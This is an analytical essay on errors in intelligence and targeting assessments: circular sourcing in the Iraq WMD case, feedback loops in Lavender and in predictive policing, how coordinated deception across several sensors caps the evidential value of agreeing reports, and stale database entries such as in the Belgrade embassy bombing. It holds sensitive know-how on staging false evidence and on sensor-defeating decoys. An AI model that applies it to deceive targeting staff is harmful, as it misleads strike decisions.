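A hundred reports from one man are still one source. If an analyst gave each a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 and treated them as independent, the combined ratio would be about 13,800, enough to raise a 10% probability to 99.9%. Nobody seems to have done this calculation, but the number of reports probably had an effect. When the agencies raised their assessment of the threat in 2000, they cited a "substantial volume" of new information.

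The apparent corroboration also made a warning seem less urgent. In autumn 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed other reporting supported the claim and, as he told the Commission, could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

Curveball helped to confirm his own story. After the invasion, coalition forces found two trailers, and he said that components in photographs of them resembled those he had described. A CIA assessment in May 2003 presented the trailers as probable mobile weapons plants and as evidence of a hidden programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the war, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting as fabricated in May 2004.

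The Commission found that heavy reliance on Curveball was the primary reason for the misjudgment about biological weapons, and that policymakers could not tell from the estimate how much it depended on him. Defense HUMINT did not even try to validate him, which the Commission called a major failure of tradecraft. The Commission found no indication that the agencies had deliberately distorted the evidence.

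Analysts reused earlier conclusions, as well as reports, as evidence. The Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* that the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the agencies for "layering", or building assessments on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments". According to the same newspaper's *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, an analyst told the Commission that confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons was built on confidence about its biological weapons. Curveball had claimed no inside knowledge of chemical weapons, so an officer searching the chemical weapons reporting for his name would not have found it.

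The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger came mainly from three reports that one foreign intelligence service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. The CIA knew this at the time. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* quotes an assessment for Vice President Dick Cheney that said the information came "exclusively from a foreign government service report that lacks crucial details". According to a memo on the Justice Department's website, US officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a year later that two "streams of reporting" suggested an attempt to buy uranium, though the officials could not confirm the reports. Two streams corroborate each other only if they have different origins, and the phrase does not specify whether these did.

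The IAEA looked at the documents behind the claim and immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An Italian journalist had given these documents to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA had not checked them. In March 2003, the CIA accepted in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* that they were not authentic. In April it recalled all three original reports because it had concluded that they were themselves based on the forged documents.

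Two governments can make the same claim from different sources. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush attributed the uranium claim to the British government. A British inquiry later found that Britain had relied on other intelligence and did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. An investigator has to trace each report to its origin before calling the agreement circular.

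### The labels used to train Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli program that scores residents of Gaza, appears to have learned from earlier designations. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool for "finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or one based on the same technology.

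The presentation describes a method called positive unlabeled learning. Developers give the program a group of people whom the military already suspects and a much larger unlabeled group. The program finds characteristics that distinguish the suspects and looks for those characteristics in everybody else. The unlabeled group contains civilians and any militants the military has not identified, and the program has no direct way to tell them apart.

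If the military found most of its suspects through their phone contacts, the program will be better at finding people with similar contacts than at finding militants in general. An officer who later treats the phone contacts and the score as separate pieces of evidence may be counting the contacts twice.

Little is public about who was in the labelled group. Fortune (2024), citing Israeli intelligence sources, reports that it included some Palestinian civil defence workers. A person quoted by GZERO Media, who worked with the training team, said some of the data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff this person did not consider militants. Human Rights Watch notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations, and warns that equally broad definitions in the training data would bias the scores. The military,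 which says Lavender is only a database, does not seem to have published the number of labels or the share that were wrong.

The compound example shows how much wrong labels can matter. Suppose that earlier analysts designated 60% of the compounds that held rockets and 10% of those that did not. A model trained on their decisions gives a high score to 50% of designated compounds and 10% of the others, regardless of what they really contain. Then:

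P(high score | rockets) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(high score | no rockets) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

The true likelihood ratio of a high score is 2.4, so the probability for the compound is 68% instead of 82%. But developers who test the model against the same designations will measure rates of 50% and 10% and report a ratio of 5. They could discover the mistake only by checking some compounds without relying on those designations.

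This also makes it harder to interpret the check in which Israeli staff found about 90% of a sample of Lavender's names correct. If the staff used the same broad definition of a militant as the people who labelled the training data, the 90% measures agreement with that definition.

One of Abraham's sources said officers were told to treat Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". If staff recorded its names as confirmed operatives and developers trained the next version on those records, the program would learn from its own output. It is not publicly known whether this has happened.

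### Models that learn from data their own outputs produced

Research on policing shows how such a loop can develop. Some police forces send officers to places where software predicts crime will happen. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software uses those records for its next prediction.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a feedback loop in predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour represents one of two neighbourhoods. Each day they draw a ball, send the only officer to the neighbourhood it represents and put the ball back. They add another ball of the same colour if the officer finds a crime there. The officer is equally good at finding crime in both neighbourhoods and never records a crime that did not happen.

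If the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn's final mix is random rather than reliably half and half, and the odds depend on the balls it contained at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

The researchers then used police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents with the second-highest area, and then with a randomly chosen one. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of the police in one comparison and 61.0% in the other. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the top area's share moved towards 100% in both comparisons.

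Adding crimes that residents reported helped considerably, because these reports do not depend on where police go. When they have the same weight as crimes that officers found, the model's formula gives the top area about 60% and 66%, which is still too high but much closer. This assumes residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which the paper acknowledges is doubtful.

Ensign and colleagues also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of data. Its predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct rates. The researchers corrected this by discarding some of the crimes that officers found, without changing the program itself. If the police go to an area 90% of the time, their method discards 90% of the crimes police discover there. This requires a record of how likely the police were to be in each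 place, which the crime reports alone do not contain.

The effect of where people look is the part that carries over best to targeting. Suppose two districts have the same number of rocket stores, and a model assigns 90% of the drones' flying hours to one district. Analysts will find roughly nine times as many rocket stores there as in the other, and a model trained on those finds will rank that district higher, even if every find is correct. To prevent this, a command could record why it watched each place and send some drones to places chosen at random.

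The simulation's numbers do not carry over to targeting. The loop could be weaker there because a military also receives reports that do not depend on the model, and because a strike may remove a site from later data. But the simulated officers record only real crimes, whereas a targeting model may learn from designations that nobody has verified. A wrong label could then produce more wrong labels, and a strike may destroy the evidence that would have corrected it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know which past designations came from a model and which of them were right, but no military appears to have published this information.

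### An earlier assessment as a prior

Analysts have a good reason to use old designations. Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and a colleague's careful assessment of this compound is a better one than the 10% that applies to walled compounds in general. The problem arises only when analysts count the same assessment more than once.

The staff could start from the 40% probability that the earlier analyst reached from the intercept. If they then add the human report, the model score and the image, all independent, they get 82%, as before, because the intercept counts once whether it enters through the prior or as a separate report. But if they also multiply the odds by the intercept's ratio of 6, they count it twice and get 96%.

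To avoid counting the same reports twice, an analyst needs to know which reports the earlier analyst used, and a database label may not include that information. The analyst also needs to know how probable the earlier judgment was, because the label "rocket store" could stand for a probability of 40% or 95%. If this information is unavailable, the analyst could use either the old label or the old reports, but not both. An analyst who uses the label could estimate its weight from how often similar labels have proved right.

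Analysts can also count a prior twice by using it to interpret new evidence. US analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, so a strong initial suspicion was reasonable. But when satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took, they set the images aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. Their suspicion had already raised their starting probability, and they then used it to dismiss evidence that should have lowered that probability.

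If an analyst dismissed the swing in the compound's yard as a disguise because the database listed a rocket store, the image would no longer lower the estimate. A check for duplicate sources would miss this second use of the database label, because the label would appear in the folder only once, as the prior. A reviewer could notice the problem only by comparing the image with the analyst's description.

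## Deception that appears as agreement between independent sources

Reports can share an origin by accident, as Curveball's did, or because an adversary arranged it. A deceiver can feed several channels at once, such as an informant, a phone line and a drone camera. The reports then agree, so any measure of conflict between them stays low and the fused score rises.

Suppose nobody stores rockets in the walled compound, but a rival wants its owner dead. The rival pays a man to tell a case officer about crates. He gets two friends to discuss "the long ones" on a phone near the gate, and he sends in a truck with pipes under a tarpaulin, which the model scores as a rocket delivery. An investigator with a complete record could trace the nomination back to the raw reporting and find no mistake. The call took place, the truck was there, and the informant said what the case officer wrote down. All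 three reports come from the rival's plan, which nobody on the staff has seen.

In its field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), the US Army advises planners to combine physical, technical and administrative means to mislead several types of enemy sensor, because this makes the false picture more credible.

The false story often enters through the weakest source because that source is the easiest to corrupt. The staff had no reason to watch this compound until the informant spoke, but afterwards they point a drone and an antenna at it and pick up the other evidence the rival has staged. A careful analyst may distrust the informant and give his report a likelihood ratio of 1, but this removes only the report's direct effect on the fused score, and the sensors are still pointed at the compound he chose. An approving officer who sees the score would think that it rests on good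 sensors.

Recalculating the score without each source in turn can reveal a source that disagrees with the others, but it gives false reassurance against this kind of deception. If three channels each have a likelihood ratio of 9 and the starting probability is 10%, the result is 99% with all three and 90% when any one is removed. The estimate looks robust because the deceiver has planted evidence in all three channels.

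### The limit that possible deception sets

Suppose that each of three channels reports a real target with probability 0.9 and a nonexistent one with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent:

P(three reports | target) = 0.9³ = 0.729

P(three reports | no target) = 0.1³ = 0.001

The likelihood ratio is 729, which raises a probability of 10% to 99%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that, if the target is absent, somebody is simulating it on all three channels, and that the simulation always works. Three false reports can then arise by chance or by design:

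P(three reports | no target) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095

The ratio falls to 0.729 / 0.05095, or about 14, and the probability to 61%. For n channels with a detection rate a, a false alarm rate b and a chance of deception d, the ratio is:

L = aⁿ / [(1 − d) × bⁿ + d]

The top of this fraction cannot exceed 1 and the bottom cannot be less than d, so L cannot exceed 1/d. With a 5% chance of deception, L is at most 20, and agreement on these channels cannot raise a 10% probability above 69%. Better sensors hardly help if the deceiver can fool them too. Cutting each false alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises the naive ratio from 729 to 729,000, but the true ratio only from 14.3 to 14.6.

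Adding channels that the deceiver also controls eventually makes things worse:

| Channels, all reporting the target | Probability if deception is impossible | Ratio with a 5% chance of deception | Probability with a 5% chance of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.2 | 41% |
| 2 | 90% | 13.6 | 60% |
| 3 | 99% | 14.3 | 61% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 13.1 | 59% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 7.0 | 44% |

The probability falls after three channels because each added channel makes it more likely that at least one will miss a real target. Ten channels that each detect a real target 90% of the time would all report it only 35% of the time, whereas in this model all ten always report a staged one.

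Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They took error rates from experiments with witnesses and assumed that 1% of line-ups were biased, in which case witnesses picked the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he was guilty. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even with one biased line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. They connect this to a rule in the Talmud that acquitted a defendant if all the judges condemned him.

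The result depends heavily on d, the chance of deception, which users of fusion software may never have to enter. With a 0.1% chance of deception, the three reports together give 98% confidence. With a 1% chance they give 88%, and with a 20% chance only 29%. A staff that wants 95% confidence from these three channels has to believe that the chance of a staged target is below about 0.3%. Such a precise figure would be hard to justify, and the chance is probably higher for the kinds of target that an adversary knows the staff are looking for.

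### What deceived commanders believed in 1944, 1999 and 2022

Historical cases are useful here only if there is evidence of what the victim believed, since a decoy deceives no one if it goes unnoticed. The best documented is Operation Fortitude, the Allied effort in 1944 to hide where they would invade France. Its southern half portrayed an army group under General George Patton in south-east England preparing to land near Calais. The Allies gave German intelligence dummy landing craft to photograph, radio traffic to intercept and reports from agents whom the British secretly controlled.

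The Germans already expected a landing near Calais, as the Allies knew from intercepts and reconnaissance. After the real landings in Normandy on 6 June, they kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Juan Pujol, the double agent whom the British called Garbo, had told them that Normandy was a diversion, and in July they awarded him the Iron Cross. He claimed to run 27 sub-agents, but all of them were fictional, so a German analyst who found that several of them agreed was comparing reports by the same author.

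Roger Hesketh, an officer who worked on Fortitude and later wrote its history, compared the plan with captured German records. He concluded that the double agents had produced most of the deception's effect and that the dummy equipment had contributed little, partly because few German aircraft got close enough to photograph it. The deception was therefore narrower in practice than it looked to its planners. Historians still dispute how much it changed German deployments, since the German commanders had their own reasons to protect Calais.

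The Allies could also read German codes, so they could check whether the story was working. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in a research collection from the US Naval Postgraduate School, treat such feedback as a key element of deception. A deceiver who has it can repair whichever channel the victim doubts.

In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, mostly from above 15,000 feet. The Yugoslavs built decoys such as guns made from logs on old truck wheels. When the bombing ended, the Pentagon announced how much equipment NATO had destroyed. NATO published lower figures in September, after its investigators had visited sites and compared pilots' reports with other evidence. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported much lower numbers from a US Air Force survey, which it said the Air Force had suppressed.

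| | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO, September 1999 | Survey reported by *Newsweek* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | About 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | Up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

The lowest figures count what investigators could verify on the ground, and the Yugoslavs had time to tow wrecks away. NATO's September figures also rely on indirect evidence such as cockpit video. The true losses may lie in between. Decoys explain only part of any gap, because pilots also missed or hit vehicles already destroyed by other pilots. NATO attributed few strikes to decoys. The case is therefore good evidence that commanders believed too many of the first reports, but it gives less support to the claim that decoys were the reason.

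*The Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their locations to ships. A US diplomat told it that Russia had claimed more HIMARS hits than there were launchers in Ukraine. Those claims may have been propaganda, and Ukraine had an interest in advertising the decoys. But firing missiles at the copies is better evidence that Russia thought they were real than claiming hits is, and the first visually confirmed loss of a Ukrainian HIMARS came only in March 2024.

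A wooden launcher deceives a camera, but newer decoys are designed to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. The Czech company Inflatech sells inflatable vehicles that it says also imitate heat and radar signatures. In 2024 Russia began mixing cheap decoy drones, such as the Gerbera, into its attacks on Ukraine, some with reflectors that make them look larger on radar. Ukraine's air force still listed Gerberas in its attack reports in early 2026. These drones are meant to make air defences waste ammunition rather than to mislead targeting staff, but they exploit the same weakness. If a camera, a heat sensor and a radar all observe the same decoy, their agreement mainly reflects how well the decoy was built.

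### How analysts try to detect deception

The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) defines deception broadly, as manipulating appearances so that they convey a false reality. The deception scholar Barton Whaley divided it into hiding what is real and showing what is false. The two usually go together. The rival has to fake a rocket delivery and also hide the pipes in the truck, so an analyst can look for signs of the pipes as well as for flaws in the fake delivery.

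Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, draws on laboratory psychology in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) to argue that people trust a small, consistent set of evidence more than a larger set with some contradictions. They also tend to accept or reject an imperfect source completely, and they overlook missing evidence. All this favours a deceiver who controls several channels and keeps them consistent. The deceiver also benefits from telling victims what they already believe, because they will then explain away whatever does not fit. During the Second World War, the British tried to discredit one of the German agents they controlled, in order to make the others look more credible, but the Germans went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

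Heuer cites Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, and 79% of the cases exploited what the victim already believed. Historians are more likely to write about deceptions that worked, so 91% is probably too high.

Greater suspicion does not reliably protect analysts from deception. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed attack plans reached the intended victim before the attack. The victims believed all five fabricated sets of plans and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. Heuer warns that analysts who are alert to deception may reject the wrong evidence, because whatever contradicts their expectations looks planted to them.

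Heuer recommended that analysts test several explanations at once, and later turned this into a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well each item fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well does not help the analyst choose between them. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's 1999 book, recommends the method for controversial questions because it leaves an audit trail of what the analysts considered.

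With the figures used for the limit, the table needs three columns instead of two:

| | Real target | Staged target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the reports | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance of all three reports | 0.729 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Probability after the reports | 61% | 38% | 1% |

The three reports almost rule out ordinary error, but they cannot distinguish a real target from a staged one. An officer who saw 61% might ask for another report of the same kind, while one who saw the 38% would want evidence that a rival could not easily have staged, such as a view inside the storeroom.

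The standard procedure may not produce that third column. Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, worry that it can make analysts easier to deceive, because it directs them to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, and not how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. For example, an analyst who detects krypton gas, which they describe as a by-product of uranium enrichment, may infer a weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government could release some to frighten its neighbours. Stech and Elsässer therefore add deception to the list of hypotheses and have analysts estimate how likely each item of evidence is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false, the two probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio.

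They also distinguish "local" deception, such as a lying informant or a faulty sensor, from "global" deception, in which an adversary coordinates what many sensors detect. A single report may look the same in both cases, but over time separate faults should produce an irregular pattern, while coordinated deception should produce a highly consistent one. They cite the British scientist R. V. Jones, who advised checking whether observations vary as much as real ones normally do, since a forger may reproduce the average but not the variation. A command could apply this to targeting by recording how often its channels agree about real targets. If they all agree on 73% of real targets, agreement on 30 sites out of 30 should raise suspicion of deception.

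### Whether the methods help

Experiments have found little evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses improves analysts' judgment. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the method with analysts from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied 50 analysts and found mixed evidence that the method reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The method may also have made their judgments less consistent and increased their errors. A separate experiment with the version that the UK Cabinet Office teaches found no significant effect on confirmation bias.

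Mandel and colleagues reduced the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. But averaging would do little against a deceiver who has given all the analysts the same false evidence.

These results are a reason to doubt the method's general benefits, but they do not settle whether it helps against deception. In the two studies by Mandel, Dhami and their colleagues, analysts estimated probabilities from information the researchers provided, and no adversary was trying to mislead them. Writing "staged" at the top of a column might help even if the rest of the procedure doesn't. Stech and Elsässer show how Japanese planners could have used their version to detect American deception before the Battle of Midway in 1942. But Stech and Elsässer already knew that the Americans had set an ambush, so the example cannot show how often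 the method would raise false alarms.

### Models with one manipulated input

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that combining several sensors does not automatically protect a model from an adversary who alters the picture but not the radar. The digit programs of Tenali and colleagues and the mood models of Wang and colleagues often followed one input when it was wrong, even though no attacker had designed that input to defeat them.

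The 2025 paper on view adversarial attacks, whose uncertainty formula appeared earlier, deals with deliberate manipulation. It notes that methods for estimating how far to trust a combined prediction usually assume that nobody has tampered with the inputs. It proposes training the model to separate the suspicious part of each input from the rest, and reports better accuracy under attack than existing methods. Such defences generally work best when the training data includes similar manipulation and most of the inputs have not been tampered with. Comparing inputs can reveal one that somebody has altered, but not a physical decoy that all the sensors observe correctly.

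Manipulation in the field can also be crude. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Radar would presumably still detect something, but the effect on the fused output would depend on how much weight the model gave the radar data. The Pentagon does not appear to have published tests of how Maven's models behave when one of their inputs is false.

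### When more channels make deception harder

The usual objection is that each extra channel gives the deceiver more work and another chance to make a mistake. The US Army accepts this point in its manual, which describes a problem it calls Jones' dilemma, after R. V. Jones. Deception generally becomes harder as the target gains more channels for checking the real situation, but the more of them the deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe the story.

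The limit of 1/d applies because the simulation always works on every channel. If each channel instead had an independent 50% chance of reporting a staged target, all three would report it only one time in eight. The ratio for three agreeing reports would rise from 14 to 101, and the probability from 61% to 92%. With six such channels, the probability would reach 99%.

Once deception is the main source of false agreement, each additional agreeing channel multiplies the odds that the target is real by about a/s, where a is the chance that the channel reports a real target and s is the chance that it reports a staged one as real. The channel helps if a is larger than s. A second camera above a good decoy has an s close to 1 and adds almost nothing. A soldier who can knock on a wooden decoy has an s close to zero, so the soldier's report could be stronger evidence than all the sensors together.

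A channel that the deceiver doesn't control is the most useful, especially if it disagrees. Suppose the original three channels are joined by a fourth that has the same 90% and 10% rates but is beyond the deceiver's reach. If it also reports the target, the probability rises from 61% to 93%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls to 15%. A program that ignores deception would still give 90% in the second case, because it would count one miss against three detections.

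Extra channels protect a staff from deception only if fooling one does not also fool the next. This depends on what the deceiver knows and can afford as well as on how the sensors work. Keeping a channel secret helps, because a deceiver cannot stage evidence for a sensor he does not know about. It also helps to collect from the channel before its operators learn from other reports what to look for. Expense alone is weak protection, since a state may be willing to spend a great deal on a decoy that draws a cruise missile. A target folder could record how hard the evidence in each report would have been to stage. The existing source grades do not measure this, because even a camera with a perfect record can photograph a decoy launcher clearly without revealing that it is fake.

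## Old and new information in a single assessment

The likelihood ratios for the walled compound did not account for the age of the information. A reliable informant and a good camera can both provide accurate reports of a place that has since changed, and those reports keep the same source grades for as long as they stay on file. To allow for this, an approving officer has to know when somebody last observed the target and how quickly that kind of fact changes, but the target folder may show neither.

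### Five dates on one record

Suppose a truck delivers crates to the compound in March and the informant sees them there later that month. Several people handle his report before anyone enters it in the target database.

| Kind of date | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The truck delivered the crates | 3 March |
| Observation | The informant saw them | 20 March |
| Report | He told his case officer | 8 June |
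| Database entry | Staff added the report to the record | 1 September |
| Last review | A reviewer opened the record and saved it unchanged | 10 February |

An officer considering a strike on 15 February needs the observation date, which is almost eleven months earlier. A screen that shows only the date of the last review makes the same information look five days old. The event date helps analysts work out whether an intercept from early March describes the same delivery.

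A review adds evidence if the reviewer looked at a new image of the storeroom, and that observation should have its own entry. If the reviewer only read the record and found no mistakes, the review adds nothing to what was known about the compound in March.

US rules keep some of these dates apart. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, staff who find that a target product is still valid add the word "REVALIDATED" and the date, and leave the production date unchanged. Records of aimpoints, the exact coordinates for a weapon, have separate fields for the dates of the coordinate, the quality check and the revalidation. But one part of the database has no revalidation fields, so staff record a revalidation there by updating the coordinate's date. A 2012 coordinate rechecked in 2016 then appears to date from 2016. All these fields record when people worked on the file, so to find out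 when anyone last observed the target, a reader has to follow the source list back to the reports and images.

New information about something nearby can have the same effect as a recent review. If the compound shares a database record with the truck depot next door, a new image of the depot is a good reason to update the record. The update also gives the compound's label a new date, although the image shows nothing about what the compound contains. Even a new image of the compound may confirm only that the building is still standing.

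### How fast a fact decays

The simplest model assumes that a fact changes at a constant rate of λ a year, however long it has already lasted. If an analyst divides t years into n short steps, the chance of no change in one step is about 1 − λt/n. The chance of no change in all n steps is that figure multiplied by itself n times, and as the steps get shorter it approaches:

P(unchanged after t years) = e^(−λt)

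Suppose analysts were 95% certain of a building's military function when they recorded it in the database, and buildings of this kind change function at a rate of 5% a year. After ten years, the entry is unchanged, but the probability that it was right and still holds is 0.95 × e^(−0.5), or about 58%.

Different facts need very different rates. The ones below are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic.

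| Fact | Rate of change | Still true after an hour | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truck is at the gate | Once every two hours | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| A man lives at an address | 20% a year | 100% | 82% | 14% |
| A building has a military function | 5% a year | 100% | 95% | 61% |

A staff could estimate the rate at which facts go out of date by checking old records. If it inspected 1,000 buildings two years after labelling them correctly and found that 95 had changed function, the rate would be about 5% a year. But peacetime rates may be much too low in a war, when displaced families move into empty barracks and soldiers move into schools. The rate may also depend on how long a fact has been true. A truck that has stood at a gate for a month is less likely to leave in the next hour than one that has just arrived.

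An old report should lose its influence in the same way as a report from an unreliable source. Suppose compounds change hands about once a year, and each new occupant has the usual 10% chance of storing rockets. The informant's report had a probability of 0.4 at a rocket store and 0.1 elsewhere, or 0.13 at a compound chosen at random. If s = e^(−λt) is the chance that the compound has not changed hands, the two figures become:

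P(report | rockets now) = s × 0.4 + (1 − s) × 0.13

P(report | no rockets now) = s × 0.1 + (1 − s) × 0.13

| Age of the informant's observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of rockets, with the other evidence fresh |
|---|---|---|
| New | 4.0 | 82% |
| Six months | 2.6 | 74% |
| One year | 1.9 | 68% |
| Three years | 1.1 | 55% |

Eventually the probability settles at 53%, the figure without the informant.

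The officer needs the observation date of each fact without which the building would not be a target, because an average age for the whole folder is misleading. Suppose a nomination rests on nine images from yesterday, which show where a building is and how to hit it, and on one ten-year-old label that gives its military function. The average age is about a year. An officer who applied the 5% rate to that average would put the label at 90% instead of 58%. With 99 new images, the average age falls to 37 days, although the label is still ten years old.

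### Time in fusion software

Software that follows moving objects usually handles the age of its information well. It keeps a track, which is a timestamped running estimate of an object's position and speed. Between observations, the program moves the estimate forward and increases its variance. Suppose a truck's position has a variance of 1 and the program adds 1 for every minute without an observation. After nine minutes the variance is 10, so a new radar reading with a variance of 1 gets 91% of the weight. With no delay, the same reading would have got half.

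The growing uncertainty also makes it harder to tell which object the next observation shows. A truck that can travel at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km after ten minutes, an area of over 300 square kilometres. If a camera then detects a similar truck inside that circle, the program may add the sighting to the old track, which still contains everything analysts believed about the first truck.

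Reports can arrive in the wrong order. An image taken at 09:40 may reach the program at 09:55, after it has used a radar reading from 09:50. If the program treats the image as the newest observation, the truck seems to jump backwards. Engineers can discard the late image, use an approximate correction, or return the track to its state at 09:40 and apply every later observation again. Recalculating gives the most accurate result, but the program has to store its earlier estimates and the observations behind them. An investigator would want those records too.

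The same mistake is easier to miss in a database of places. If a drone films an empty storeroom in April and the informant's account of seeing crates there in March arrives in June, a database that replaces earlier reports with the latest one will list the crates as still there.

A label such as "rocket store" usually has no variance that grows with time, so developers may add an expiry rule. A one-year limit is easy to apply, but it gives a report full weight after 364 days and none after 366. Expiry also needs to work differently for targets and protected places. If a military label expires, the safe response is to hold the strike until somebody checks. If the program deletes a school's entry when it expires, the school loses its protection only because nobody has checked it recently.

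A model that receives a label without a date cannot make these adjustments. If half the labels in its training data are new and 95% reliable, and half are ten years old and 58% reliable, it will learn to treat them all as about 76% reliable. Adding the age as an input helps only if the developers know which old labels had become wrong.

Language models that answer questions from stored documents can also mix old and new facts. A search program picks the passages that best match the question, and an outdated passage may match as well as its replacement. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH* with facts that had changed over time. Outdated passages substantially lowered the accuracy of the answers and could mislead a model even when the current information was also available. Filtering by document date would help, but it could miss old information in new documents, such as a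 memo written last week that summarises a survey from ten years ago.

The information a model learned in training also has an uncertain date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compared models' knowledge with successive versions of the same documents. That knowledge often matched versions from well before the models' stated cutoff dates, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. A cutoff date, like the date of a database review, therefore doesn't reliably show how old the information is.

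### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said they had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supplied the Yugoslav military. The Chinese government rejected this explanation. The fullest official accounts are two testimonies from that July, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* by CIA director Tenet (1999) and *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* by deputy defense secretary Hamre (1999).

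The CIA had the right street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber needs coordinates. In April an intelligence officer tried to find the building on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked it. According to the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), the maps also lacked street numbers, so the officer had to work out the position from the addresses of other buildings in the area. The officer used intersection and resection, land navigation methods for fixing the position of a distant point. These methods give only an approximate location, and the officer chose a building about 300 metres from the right one.

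Old information made the check that should have caught that mistake fail, though it had little to do with the mistake itself. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every military and intelligence database that listed it still had the old site, about four miles away, so it did not appear when staff looked for protected buildings near the target. They did find an athletic facility, and chose to attack at midnight so that it would be empty. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the target, and the building could pass for an administrative headquarters.

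Updating a map can make an old fact on it look current. A 1992 map showed no building at the embassy's new site. The 1997 version showed one, without a name, but still placed the embassy in the old part of the city. The Department of Defense's *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) records that officials reviewed the map again in 1998. The new date was accurate for the building's outline but not for the embassy's location.

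Several databases agreed on the embassy's location because none of them recorded its move. US officials had visited the new building, and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them about the target. Three days after the bombing, intelligence officials said they had found no message reporting the move. In July, Tenet told Congress about a 1997 report that contained the correct address. The report was mainly about something else, and nobody had entered the address in a database. He added that embassies got little attention because the databases existed to catalogue targets. A news report in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000) described the failure to update a targeting database as the most critical mistake that the Pentagon's reviews had found.

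The decay model would probably not have flagged the embassy's address as doubtful. If embassies move at a rate of 2% a year, a three-year-old address still has a 94% chance of being right. But a no-strike list with 200 such addresses would contain about 12 wrong ones. So a search that finds no protected building near a target is weaker evidence than the reliability of any one entry suggests.

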